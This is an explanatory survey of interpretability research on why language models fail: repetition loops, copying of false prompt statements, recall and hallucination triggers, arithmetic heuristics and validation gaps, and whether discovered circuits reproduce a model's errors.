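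Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 never looped on the 2025 AIME problems or on a sample of 200 graduate-level science questions. Both models date from 2025, so these results may not hold for their successors. Somewhat newer models can still loop when they act in an environment. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) asks models to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Claude Opus 4.5 kept returning to the same pages in 92% of hard tasks and succeeded in only 1% of those. In nearly all such cases, its written reasoning included statements that it was revisiting pages. These loops are repeated actions and need not involve repeated text.

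### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on a task where they knew the correct probability of every step, to find out how learning errors could cause loops. The model receives a list of connections in a graph. A start node leads to a central node with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one branch. The training text consists of walks to the goal. Each step moves closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

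Most of this is easy to learn, because jumping back only requires copying the name of the start node, and along a branch there is only one way forward. The hard part is the central node, where the model has to work out which of the five branches leads to the goal.

If it can't, training pushes it to split the probability of moving forward evenly over all five branches, giving each 0.7/5 = 0.14. The jump back keeps its 0.3 and is now the most probable single step. Greedy decoding therefore goes repeatedly from the start to the centre and back, although the training walks moved forward more than twice as often as they jumped back. With *n* branches, this happens whenever 0.3 is greater than 0.7/*n*, so three branches are enough.

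A transformer with about 85 million parameters behaved much like this. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, whereas picking a branch at random would succeed 20% of the time. When the researchers shortened the branches, the model learned to pick the right one, and the loops almost disappeared. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained the models after a reader found an error in their code.)

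The model was large enough to represent the correct solution, but training did not find it. Spreading probability across the branches is a kind of shortcut because it gives a fairly low loss without computing which branch is right. This supports the idea that loops come from a compromise made in training, but it doesn't identify a circuit. The argument would apply to any system that was trained to match probabilities and couldn't tell the branches apart.

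The same thing is harder to show in real reasoning, where nobody can list all the possible next steps. Pipis and colleagues examined one AIME problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, on which OpenThinker3-1.5B endlessly repeated that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. They cut off its answer just before the final loop and had both student and teacher continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, as judge, found a useful insight in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. This fits the explanation, since the student assigned little probability to steps that would make progress.

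### Errors that come back

Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In a second version of the task, each training walk followed a randomly chosen branch to its end and started again if the goal wasn't there. The model only had to learn to give each branch a probability of 0.2.

The model learned this almost correctly, with errors of a few percentage points. But the errors were similar each time it returned to the centre, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same wrong branch. On average, the model entered its most-visited branch about 12 times, and it found the goal in only 44% of tests. With some randomness in decoding, its success rate rose to about 99%.

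To check whether the model was just copying its own earlier choice, the researchers looked at the second most probable branch, which greedy decoding never takes. This branch stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, so the errors persisted even for branches the model had not chosen.

Lowering the probability of already-visited branches by 0.1 in the training walks stopped the trained model from revisiting branches under greedy decoding. Training can also reduce looping in a real reasoning model. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two ways of rewarding Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, and the version that rewarded individual steps reduced looping from 48% to 27%. However, its definition of looping is broad and includes any answer with more than 20 self-correction phrases.

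Neither mechanism explains why a loop becomes harder to leave as it goes on. In the first graph task, the probability of jumping back stayed roughly constant however long the loop lasted. Pipis and colleagues then replaced one training example in 1,000 with a walk that only bounced between the start and the centre. With this change, the probability of jumping back climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. A small amount of repetitive training text can therefore teach a model to continue loops, even if it has little effect on whether they start.

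### Temperature and penalties

Developers usually advise users to run reasoning models at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. The temperature divides the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities, so lowering it makes the most probable token even more probable. Suppose a loop is 20 tokens long and, at a temperature of 1, the repeating token at each position has a probability of 0.99 and one other token has 0.01. The chance of leaving the loop in one pass is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of repeating at each position rise from 99:1 to 9,801:1, and the chance of leaving falls to about 0.2%.

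Chen and Wang measured the effect of temperature on prompts for structured output, without top-p sampling, so that no position could be restricted to a single token. At a temperature of 0.6, 53 of Qwen3-4B's 360 outputs and 40 of Llama-3.1-8B's looped until they reached the length limit. At a temperature of 1, the figures were 24 and 0. But at that temperature, Llama produced at least 90% of the requested items in only 23% of its outputs, compared with 53% at its default settings.

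In reasoning models too, a higher temperature reduces looping without fixing its cause. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured how often models that failed AIME problems kept returning to a line of reasoning they had already rejected. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did so in 83% of failures with greedy decoding and 48% with top-p sampling. In the first graph task, when the training walks also included wrong branches, the model still needed an average of 67 steps at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner would need 25. Numerical loops on LoopBench also persisted at a temperature of 1.

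Another approach is to penalise repetition directly. A popular method called DRY lowers the logit of any token that would extend an exact copy of earlier text, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copy. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. Chen and Wang found that the penalty stays small in JSON, because these characters are so frequent that the counted copies stay short. Across five models and 1,800 structured outputs, 319 looped to the length limit at default settings and 150 did so with DRY. None did after the researchers added a penalty that grows with the number of repeats.

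Penalties suppress copying that the user wants as well as loops. When users asked for exact repetition, the success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%, both with DRY alone and with the added penalty. Ablating induction heads involves a similar trade-off.

### Competing causes or links in a chain

Explanations of repetition loops based on training data, weights and decoding are mostly compatible, since each can describe part of the cause. Training text contains useful repetition, so models learn to copy. When a model finds no good next step, it falls back on an easy one, such as restating what it has just written. Each restatement gives the copying mechanism more text to copy, and the decoding rule determines whether the model still has any chance of leaving the loop.

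Hiding repeats in training, editing neurons and penalising repeated tokens can all work because each breaks the chain at a different point, so the success of one doesn't rule out the others. This also suggests that remedies late in the chain should shorten loops more than they prevent them. With Chen and Wang's added penalty, loops still began in 14 of 720 outputs from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but typically ended after five or six repeats.

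The one real disagreement is about what mainly causes loops. Fu and colleagues argue that language itself does, which implies that even a model that had learned it perfectly would loop under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues mainly blame learning errors, so better models should rarely loop. QwQ-32B's 4% looping rate under greedy decoding favours Pipis and colleagues' view, at least for mathematics. But the two groups studied different tasks, and mathematical problems have a clear end point that open-ended writing lacks.

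The evidence is weakest for the link between the start of a loop and the model's internal mechanisms. Pipis and colleagues explain how loops start but do not locate any components involved, and most of the ablation studies concern loops that have already begun.

### Warning signs before the text repeats

If a model gets stuck before its wording repeats, someone watching it might be able to step in. Duan and colleagues looked for this stage in statement loops. They averaged the model's internal vectors over each sentence, sorted the sentences into 200 groups by similarity, and tracked how the model moved between groups. Before a loop, the model began to cycle through the same few groups, repeating its meaning while still using different words.

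Their early warning works as follows:

1. A linear classifier gives each new sentence a score for how much its internal vector resembles those from loops.
2. The detector subtracts a typical score for normal text and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero.
3. It raises the alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

For Phi-4-reasoning, the detector caught 74% of loops in advance and raised false alarms on 28% of normal outputs. The test used roughly equal numbers of looping and normal outputs, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. If 5% of outputs ended in loops, 1,000 outputs would give 37 correct alarms and 266 false ones, so about one alarm in eight would be right.

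Duan and colleagues compared the detector only with a version that raised the alarm after a single high total. That version caught slightly more loops but gave false alarms on 40% to 62% of normal outputs. They did not compare it with a detector that reads only the output, which could use a separate model to check whether recent sentences mean the same thing. Circular meaning should be visible in the text, so the internal vectors may add little.

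In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used attention instead. Their classifier sorts partly written answers into four types, from direct answers to persistent loops, with an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 89.8%. One of its three inputs is the length of the output so far, which anyone can measure without looking inside the model, so we can't tell from the score alone how much attention contributes. When the classifier detected trouble, the researchers shifted the model's attention back towards its normal pattern, which lowered the loop rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. This reduction is better evidence than the classifier's score that attention plays a part in loops.

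Loop detectors need to be compared with classifiers that use only the text, and *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) made this comparison for ordinary reasoning errors. It predicted from the first step of a solution whether the final answer would be right. A classifier that used the model's internal vectors reached an AUC-ROC of 0.787, and the internal vectors scored 0.197 higher than a simple classifier that used only the words of the same step. A stronger text classifier might have narrowed the gap.

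## Copying errors, false recall and wrong sums in larger models

In a repetition loop, a model copies its own text. It can also copy a false statement from the user's prompt, even when it would have answered correctly without it. Researchers have traced this error, and some mistakes in recalling facts and checking sums, to shortcuts inside full-sized models. They have more often shown that a shortcut exists than measured how many errors it causes.

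### Copying a false statement over a known fact

A typical test prompt contains the sentence "The official language of Australia is Indonesian", then repeats it without the last word. Induction heads promote "Indonesian", while the model's stored knowledge promotes "English". A few heads lower the logit of a word they attend to, which is the opposite of copying.

Suppose that copying adds 6 to the logit of "Indonesian", stored knowledge adds 3 to the logit of "English", and the suppressing heads subtract 1 from the logit of "Indonesian". The false answer, "Indonesian", then has the higher logit, 5 to 3. If the suppressing heads were five times as strong, they would subtract 5, and the correct answer, "English", would have the higher logit, 3 to 1.

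Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, re-examined three earlier studies of this competition. They used 10,000 prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, and each prompt began with a false statement about a fact that the model otherwise got right. GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 412 of its prompts. The researchers then strengthened two suppressing heads in its last two layers by multiplying those heads' attention to the planted word. Multiplying it by five raised the true answers to 5,032, and by ten to 5,274. When they strengthened random heads in the same layers by similar amounts, the model mostly kept repeating the falsehood.

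The earlier studies disagreed about whether the suppressing heads suppress words that conflict with what the model knows or suppress copying in general. To find out, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statements with true ones, so that the prompt now gave English as the official language. Strengthening the heads made the answers worse. With ten times the attention, both models gave the right answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia often wrote "the" or "also" instead. Heads that suppressed only falsehoods would not have affected true statements, so these heads seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

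The rise to 5,274 also overstates how often GPT-2 used stored knowledge. In 62.3% of its prompts, the subject of the sentence contained the true answer, as "Toyota Camry" contains the name of its maker. With the heads at ten times their normal strength, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. It may have copied many of its true answers from the subject instead of recalling them.

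About 29% of Pythia-6.9B's prompts contained such a hint, and the hints made less difference. On the prompts without one, strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%, correcting only about one in seven of the larger model's failures.

The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. When the false statement had a different structure from the question, starting with "Consider" and the subject, GPT-2 gave 2,186 true answers without any change to its heads. When both sentences had this structure, it gave only 45. This fits the induction explanation, because an induction head depends on a match between the current text and earlier text. But a tester could find the same pattern by rewording prompts, without knowing about induction heads.

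A head's role can also depend on the topic. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the planted word when the correct answer was a place, but favoured the correct answer when that answer was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so researchers who rank heads by average effect would miss it.

### Removing attention

Mamba language models have no attention heads. They use a state-space layer instead, which carries a running summary of the text forward and does not look back at individual tokens. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compares five Mamba models with Pythia models of similar size. Both families were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer.

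The researchers used 111 facts, about half of them national capitals. They placed a false version of each fact, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements and then asked each model about that fact. The table gives the results for texts of 31 lines, along with the number of facts each model got right without the text.

| Size (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeats falsehood | Mamba repeats falsehood | Facts Pythia knew | Facts Mamba knew |
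|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 38.4% | 36.9% | 5 | 15 |
| 410M / 370M | 94.6% | 50.8% | 41 | 54 |
| 1B / 790M | 97.3% | 70.9% | 27 | 97 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 96.4% | 29.4% | 83 | 105 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95.5% | 76.3% | 95 | 103 |

The smallest models often failed to repeat even a true statement from the text, so Sadi and colleagues did not interpret those models' results. In the other four pairs, Mamba repeated the falsehood much less often than Pythia. The gap remained on facts that both models knew, so greater knowledge doesn't explain it. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 such cases and Mamba in 210.

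Mamba might also have resisted the falsehoods because it couldn't find them in the text. To check, the researchers added true statements about facts the models hadn't learned. Mamba-2.8B gave the right answer in seven of eight cases, so it could usually retrieve information from the text. But eight cases are very few, and retrieval may be less reliable when the text conflicts with a stored fact. When the texts were 31 lines long instead of nine, the share of falsehoods Mamba-2.8B repeated fell from 93.7% to 76.3%, while Pythia-2.8B's fell only from 99.7% to 95.5%. Some of Mamba's apparent resistance may therefore come from forgetting what was in the text.

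The comparison shows that architecture affects how readily a model adopts a statement from its prompt. It is weaker evidence about attention itself, because the two families also differ in other ways and the researchers did not examine the models' internal workings. The prompts also began with two examples that asked the model to answer only from the text, so a Pythia model that named Sydney was following the instructions, even though it was wrong about Australia.

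Sadi and colleagues also tested recall without any helpful or misleading text. They asked the two largest models 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions mostly about obscure facts. Each model answered three correctly, which the researchers took as evidence that removing attention leaves failures of recall unchanged. But both scores were so close to zero that the test could hardly have detected a difference. The models did differ on the easier facts in the table, most of all at the third size, where Mamba recalled 97 and Pythia 27.

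### Giving copying its own component

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, kept the rest of the model and added an explicit component for copying. It chooses each token as follows:

1. The ordinary output layer gives a probability *c* to an extra token that stands for copying.
2. The copying component divides its weight among the earlier positions in the text and adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token. It can also put a share *s* on an option that means "none of these".
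3. The model mixes the two sets of probabilities. The copying component gets a share λ = *c* × (1 − *s*), and the ordinary output layer gets the rest.

For example, if *c* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2, then λ is 0.4. If the copying component gives "Indonesian" a probability of 0.9 and the ordinary output layer gives it 0.1, the final probability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without this copying component, then tested them on sequences of random tokens repeated once. Models with full attention and the component predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every length tested. When the whole text was 2,048 tokens long, the ordinary model did worse than uniform guessing. On texts of 128 tokens, the models with the component used four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. The component seems to do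 much of the copying that induction heads do in ordinary models.

The researchers did not test whether these models copy falsehoods more often, which better copying could cause. But λ shows how much weight the model gives to the copying component for each token, whereas in an ordinary model researchers have to estimate the effects of many heads. Repeating the planted-fact experiment and recording λ would show whether the false answers come from the copying component or from the remaining induction heads.

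### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Models also give made-up answers when the prompt contains nothing false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in October 2024, answers a question. They built an approximate version of the model in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the feed-forward layers, and traced which features influenced an answer. They then changed the same features in the original model to check the result.

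When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". They explain the difference like this:

- Any question from a user activates "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
- An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that default.
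- A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the other two groups and allow an answer.

Changing the features mostly had the expected effects. When the researchers activated the features for known entities and answers in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the features for known answers in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

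The shortcut is to treat a familiar name as a sign that the model can answer correctly. This is often right, since a model usually has more information about people whose names it recognises. It failed when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the features for known entities and answers were weakly active, and when the researchers strongly suppressed them, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

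This explains why the model answered, but not why it chose that paper. The model probably chose it because both Karpathy and the paper are associated with deep learning. Models made similar guesses after fine-tuning, giving the same programming language for people who shared a city.

Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how many false answers this mechanism causes. The Karpathy answer is a single example, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so other parts of the model must contribute. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases for the paper.

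Once a model gives a false answer, it often adds further errors. Sadi and colleagues collected 111 responses in which three chat models stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When asked for that fact separately, the models got it right in only two cases, so they had rarely given a wrong answer when they could recall the right one. Replacing the first wrong fact with the right one reduced the share of responses with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%, but replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well. For obscure questions like these, the main failure was answering without the necessary knowledge, as in the Karpathy case.

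### Wrong facts triggered by a few words

In large models, the closest analogue to a skip-trigram bug is a false answer that depends on a few scattered words in the prompt. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but OLMo-7B may name Elton John, who was born in England. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes this error more likely, because Elton John wrote songs for the film.

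The researchers call such a trigger a subsequence, meaning some of the prompt's tokens in their original order, with gaps allowed. They define its association with a wrong answer as

log(*P*(wrong answer, given that the prompt contains the trigger) / *P*(wrong answer))

If a wrong answer appears in 2% of all outputs but in 40% of outputs for prompts containing the trigger, the association is ln 20, or about 3. If the triggers act independently, their associations add up. If the right and wrong answers are about equally common overall, the model errs when the wrong answer has the larger total.

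To trace a trigger, the researchers use these steps:

1. They make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones.
2. They run the model on the variants and record which outputs contain the wrong answer.
3. They score each token of the original prompt by its association with the wrong answer and keep the best 20. They then add one more token to each, keep the best 20 combinations, and repeat.
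4. They put the final trigger into otherwise different text and count how often the same wrong answer comes back.

The method uses the model's token vectors to find similar tokens, but otherwise needs only inputs and outputs.

When the triggers were half as long as the original prompts, Llama-70B gave the same wrong answer in an average of 46.5% of tests. With triggers chosen by the next best method, it did so in 19.8%. The results varied between tasks, from 18.7% for questions with false premises to 86.8% for one kind of question about numbers.

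In another example, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from its web address but described the paper that introduced Adam, a popular training algorithm. Fragments of the address produced the same error even when the rest of the prompt was random text. A trigger that still works after such changes is more informative than one that matters only in the original prompt. However, these percentages measure how reliably a trigger reproduces a known error, not what share of all false answers have triggers.

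The study also doesn't establish that the split between QK and OV circuits causes these errors. Sun and colleagues prove that transformers can represent subsequences, and they write the output of a simplified final layer as a sum of associations, much like the sum of skip-trigrams for a one-layer model. This shows that attention heads could produce such errors. But they did not ablate or patch any heads to test whether the heads actually produce them, and feed-forward layers could produce the same pattern of outputs.

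Their analysis of OLMo-7B's training text suggests a simpler explanation than interference between stored phrases: the model may have learned which words occur together. For each trigger, they measured how often documents containing it also contained the wrong answer. This frequency had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error.

A skip-trigram bug should produce a different pattern. "Keep" often appears with "bay" in ordinary text, but "keep in bay" almost never occurs. Researchers could therefore look for triggers that reproduce an error and that, in the training data, rarely appear whole with the wrong answer but often appear with it in part. They would then have to change a head's attention and its OV output separately to find out whether the head is responsible.

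### Sums from many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out intermediate steps. They focused on Llama-3-8B and found similar results in Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The results describe how these models, which date from 2021 to 2024, do arithmetic, not the limits of what current AI systems can do.

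In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit recovered 96% of the model's performance on sums it got right. About 200 neurons in each of those later layers were enough for each operation.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and promotes numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The model therefore relies on what the researchers call a "bag of heuristics", rather than a table of memorised sums or the column method taught in schools.

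The table shows how three such rules could together produce the answer to 226 − 68. Each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits it. The first rule is based on the neuron just described, while the other two rules and the strength of 1 are illustrative.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
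| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 161 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all three. If the neurons for the last rule failed to respond to this sum, 158 would tie with 168, and a small influence from elsewhere in the model could determine which one it outputs.

Ablations support this explanation of correct answers. Turning off all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The remaining rules still promoted the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. Turning off neurons for several rules that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy much more than turning off the same number of neurons for other rules.

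There is much less evidence about errors. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, which counts against the explanation that too few rules applied to them. But the total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. Some neurons may fail to respond when they should, or may promote the right number too weakly.

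The difference was small, and the researchers did not report how strongly the same neurons promoted the wrong answers. In the example, 158 could get all three votes and still lose if 168 got four. Comparing how strongly the neurons promote the right answer and the model's actual answer would better test whether the rules cause the mistake.

The rules also developed early, accounting for most of Pythia-6.9B's arithmetic by training step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model first did arithmetic well. Training then gradually added to them, and the researchers found no sign that a different method had come first or later took over. This fits the idea that training keeps rules that usually work.

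Lindsey and colleagues found related rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model uses one feature to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. The same feature helps it predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model can add 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A fault in the shared feature could therefore affect both sums and citations, although the researchers did not report one.

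### Checking whether the numbers match

A model that can add correctly may still fail to detect a wrong sum. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models from 2024 short solutions to word problems and asked whether each was valid. Some faulty solutions stated that 5 + 8 = 16 but concluded that Jane has 13 apples. Others made the same error and concluded that she has 16. The table shows how often the models both rejected the faulty solution and accepted a correct version of it.

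| Model | Only the sum is wrong | Sum and final answer are wrong but match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models got every one of these sums right when they had to complete it themselves, so a lack of arithmetic skill can't explain the low scores.

Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to "consistency heads", which attend strongly from the digits of the final answer to the digits of the sum when the two match. These heads respond similarly to two correct numbers and two identical wrong ones. Checking for a match is a shortcut that detects errors when only one of the numbers is wrong. The researchers predicted from the heads' behaviour that models would struggle with matching errors, and the second column of results confirms this. Someone testing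 only the outputs could have thought of the same case, but the mechanism gave the researchers a specific reason to test it.

To test whether the heads cause the failures, the researchers ran the models on solutions with matching errors. In a few consistency heads (six in Qwen2.5-1.5B), they replaced the attention pattern with one from a solution where only the sum was wrong. All four models then caught many more of the matching errors. This is good evidence that the heads influence the judgement, but the researchers also multiplied the new attention patterns by more than three, so the heads' normal influence may be smaller.

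The researchers then asked why the models didn't use their ability to add. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13 of 28, but a simple classifier could read the correct sum from the residual stream only in later layers. The model therefore seems to compare the written numbers before it has finished computing the correct sum. When the researchers added the residual-stream vector from layer 22 back into layer 1, the model's accuracy on matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on the other kind.

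Phi-3-Mini also fits this explanation. It caught the most matching errors, and it was the only model in which the classifier could read the correct sum fairly well from the middle layers.

The experiment covered only additions of two single-digit numbers in eight sentence patterns, so the size of the gap may differ for other problems. The distinction between the two kinds of error still matters for testing, because people who make a mistake in a sum usually carry the wrong number through to the final answer. A test that changes only one number will therefore make a model look better at checking work than it is.

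## Whether circuits that explain correct answers also reproduce the wrong ones

The consistency heads that help a model detect some wrong sums also make it accept others. If most errors arose this way, from a useful mechanism applied where it doesn't fit, a circuit that explains a model's correct answers should also reproduce its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on several published and automatically discovered circuits. Most of them gave the right answer on many prompts that the full model got wrong.

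### The circuit for choosing a name

The main example is the name-copying task, in which GPT-2 small has to predict who received something. In the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", Courtney is the subject and Sara is the recipient.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does this by elimination:

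1. At the second "Courtney", several heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where. Some of them are induction heads.
2. At the last word of the prompt, four inhibition heads read this information and change the queries of the name-mover heads, which then pay less attention to "Courtney".
3. The name movers attend mainly to "Sara" and raise its logit.

The circuit also includes the backup heads and two heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. This procedure does not depend on the hospital or the bone.

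To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated all the other heads, replacing each head's output with its average on similar prompts that mention three different names. In the full model, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and the circuit kept 87% of this lead. The circuit failed a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two leads then differed by up to 3.09, depending on which heads were removed, so the circuit must have left out other components that can do the task.

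When errors are rare, they barely affect the average lead, so a circuit can nearly match that average without reproducing them. Suppose the right name leads by 3.6 on 99 prompts and trails by 0.5 on the hundredth, so the model's average lead is 3.559. A circuit with the same leads on the first 99 prompts, but a lead of 0.5 for the right name on the hundredth, averages 3.569, which is almost identical.

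### Exact error agreement

Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the prompts into those the full model got right and those it got wrong, and measured how often a circuit gave the model's answer in each group. Exact error agreement is this share for the prompts the model got wrong. The name task has only two candidate answers, so a circuit that does not reproduce the model's error gives the right name. In tasks with more candidates, the circuit may give a different wrong answer, which also counts as a disagreement.

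They compared the published circuit with circuits from three automated methods, which search for a small set of connections that matches the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, including on prompts the model gets wrong. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that each circuit matched. Mean ablation replaces outputs with their averages, and resample ablation replaces them with outputs from another prompt.

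| Circuit | Size | Correct answers, mean | Errors, mean | Correct answers, resample | Errors, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning (average of three) | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

Under mean ablation, the circuits chose the right name on 58% to 89% of the prompts where the model chose the wrong one. EAP-IG's circuit reproduced the most errors, but it has 16 times as many connections as ACDC's. Error agreement was between 8.1% and 44.0% under a third kind of ablation, which replaces outputs with constants trained to bring the circuit's probabilities close to the model's.

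Circuits did not always match a model's correct answers better than its errors. In the docstring task, a small attention-only model has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation, and it chose the wrong name on 35% of prompts. Under mean ablation, a published circuit of eight heads matched 77.1% of the correct answers and 35.8% of the errors, but an EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections matched 65.6% of the correct answers and 69.4% of the errors. The EAP-IG circuit therefore disagreed with the model about a third of the time in both groups, so it isn't a very accurate account of either. The usual gap returned with trained constants, when this circuit matched about 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the errors.

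The researchers also tested larger models on subtraction and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On the harder ARC questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2-2B's connections matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors.

### Rare errors, close calls and simple biases

The gap remained at most circuit sizes on the harder ARC questions, even though Gemma got 38% of them wrong during the circuit search. A scarcity of errors in the search may therefore not fully explain the gap, though it could contribute on the name task, where the model got only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts wrong.

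Giving errors half of the total weight in the search raised ACDC's agreement with the model on errors in the name task from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Across 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, this would mean matching about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers had a similar effect.

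Errors also tend to have small margins. If the margin for "Courtney" is only 0.2, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired errors with correct answers that had similar margins. For Llama-3.1-8B on the harder ARC questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the paired correct answers. Small margins can therefore account for the whole gap between correct answers and errors here. For Gemma on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained at three circuit sizes even with this pairing.

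On the name task, margins explain much less. Under mean ablation, the published circuit matched the full model on 94.9% of its close correct answers but only 14.8% of its errors. Random inaccuracies would reverse close answers in both directions about equally often, so this circuit must systematically favour the recipient more than the full model does.

The circuit may therefore lack only a general bias towards the subject's name. One of the more elaborate remedies replaced the ablated outputs with values from prompts the model got wrong, but adding a constant bonus to that name worked at least as well, so the remedy's success is poor evidence of a mechanism. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on the harder ARC questions, a constant adjustment for each answer option raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and improved agreement on correct answers. This suggests that part of the gap there arose because the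 circuit lost the model's overall preferences between options. On the name task, however, a constant bonus recovered far fewer errors than restoring the right components.

### Restoring 63 components

The researchers searched for missing components to add back to the published circuit. They considered 3,574 candidates, each the output of one head at one position, such as the recipient's name or a fixed distance from the end of the prompt. They used gradients to pick promising candidates, tested these alone and in groups, and favored those that reproduced errors without losing many correct answers. Adding the 63 they selected more than tripled the size of the circuit.

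The researchers then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The published circuit reproduced 32 of these errors (14.2%), and the extended one reproduced 169 (75.1%). Agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points, or 106 prompts, from 99.34% to 98.93%. On another 5,200 prompts, it fell by 0.85 points.

Two controls make this result more convincing. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, so restoring more of the model helps a little regardless of which parts are restored. A constant bonus for the subject's name, set to lose as many correct answers as the extension did, reproduced 20.4%. The extension also raised agreement on both errors and correct answers under resample ablation.

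### How a bone changes the choice of name

Zhang and colleagues traced the 137 errors that the extension added. They took the changed signal that the inhibition heads read from the second mention of the subject and copied it into the queries of the name-copying heads in the published circuit. This alone made the published circuit choose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts, because the inhibition heads were no longer steering attention away from the subject strongly enough.

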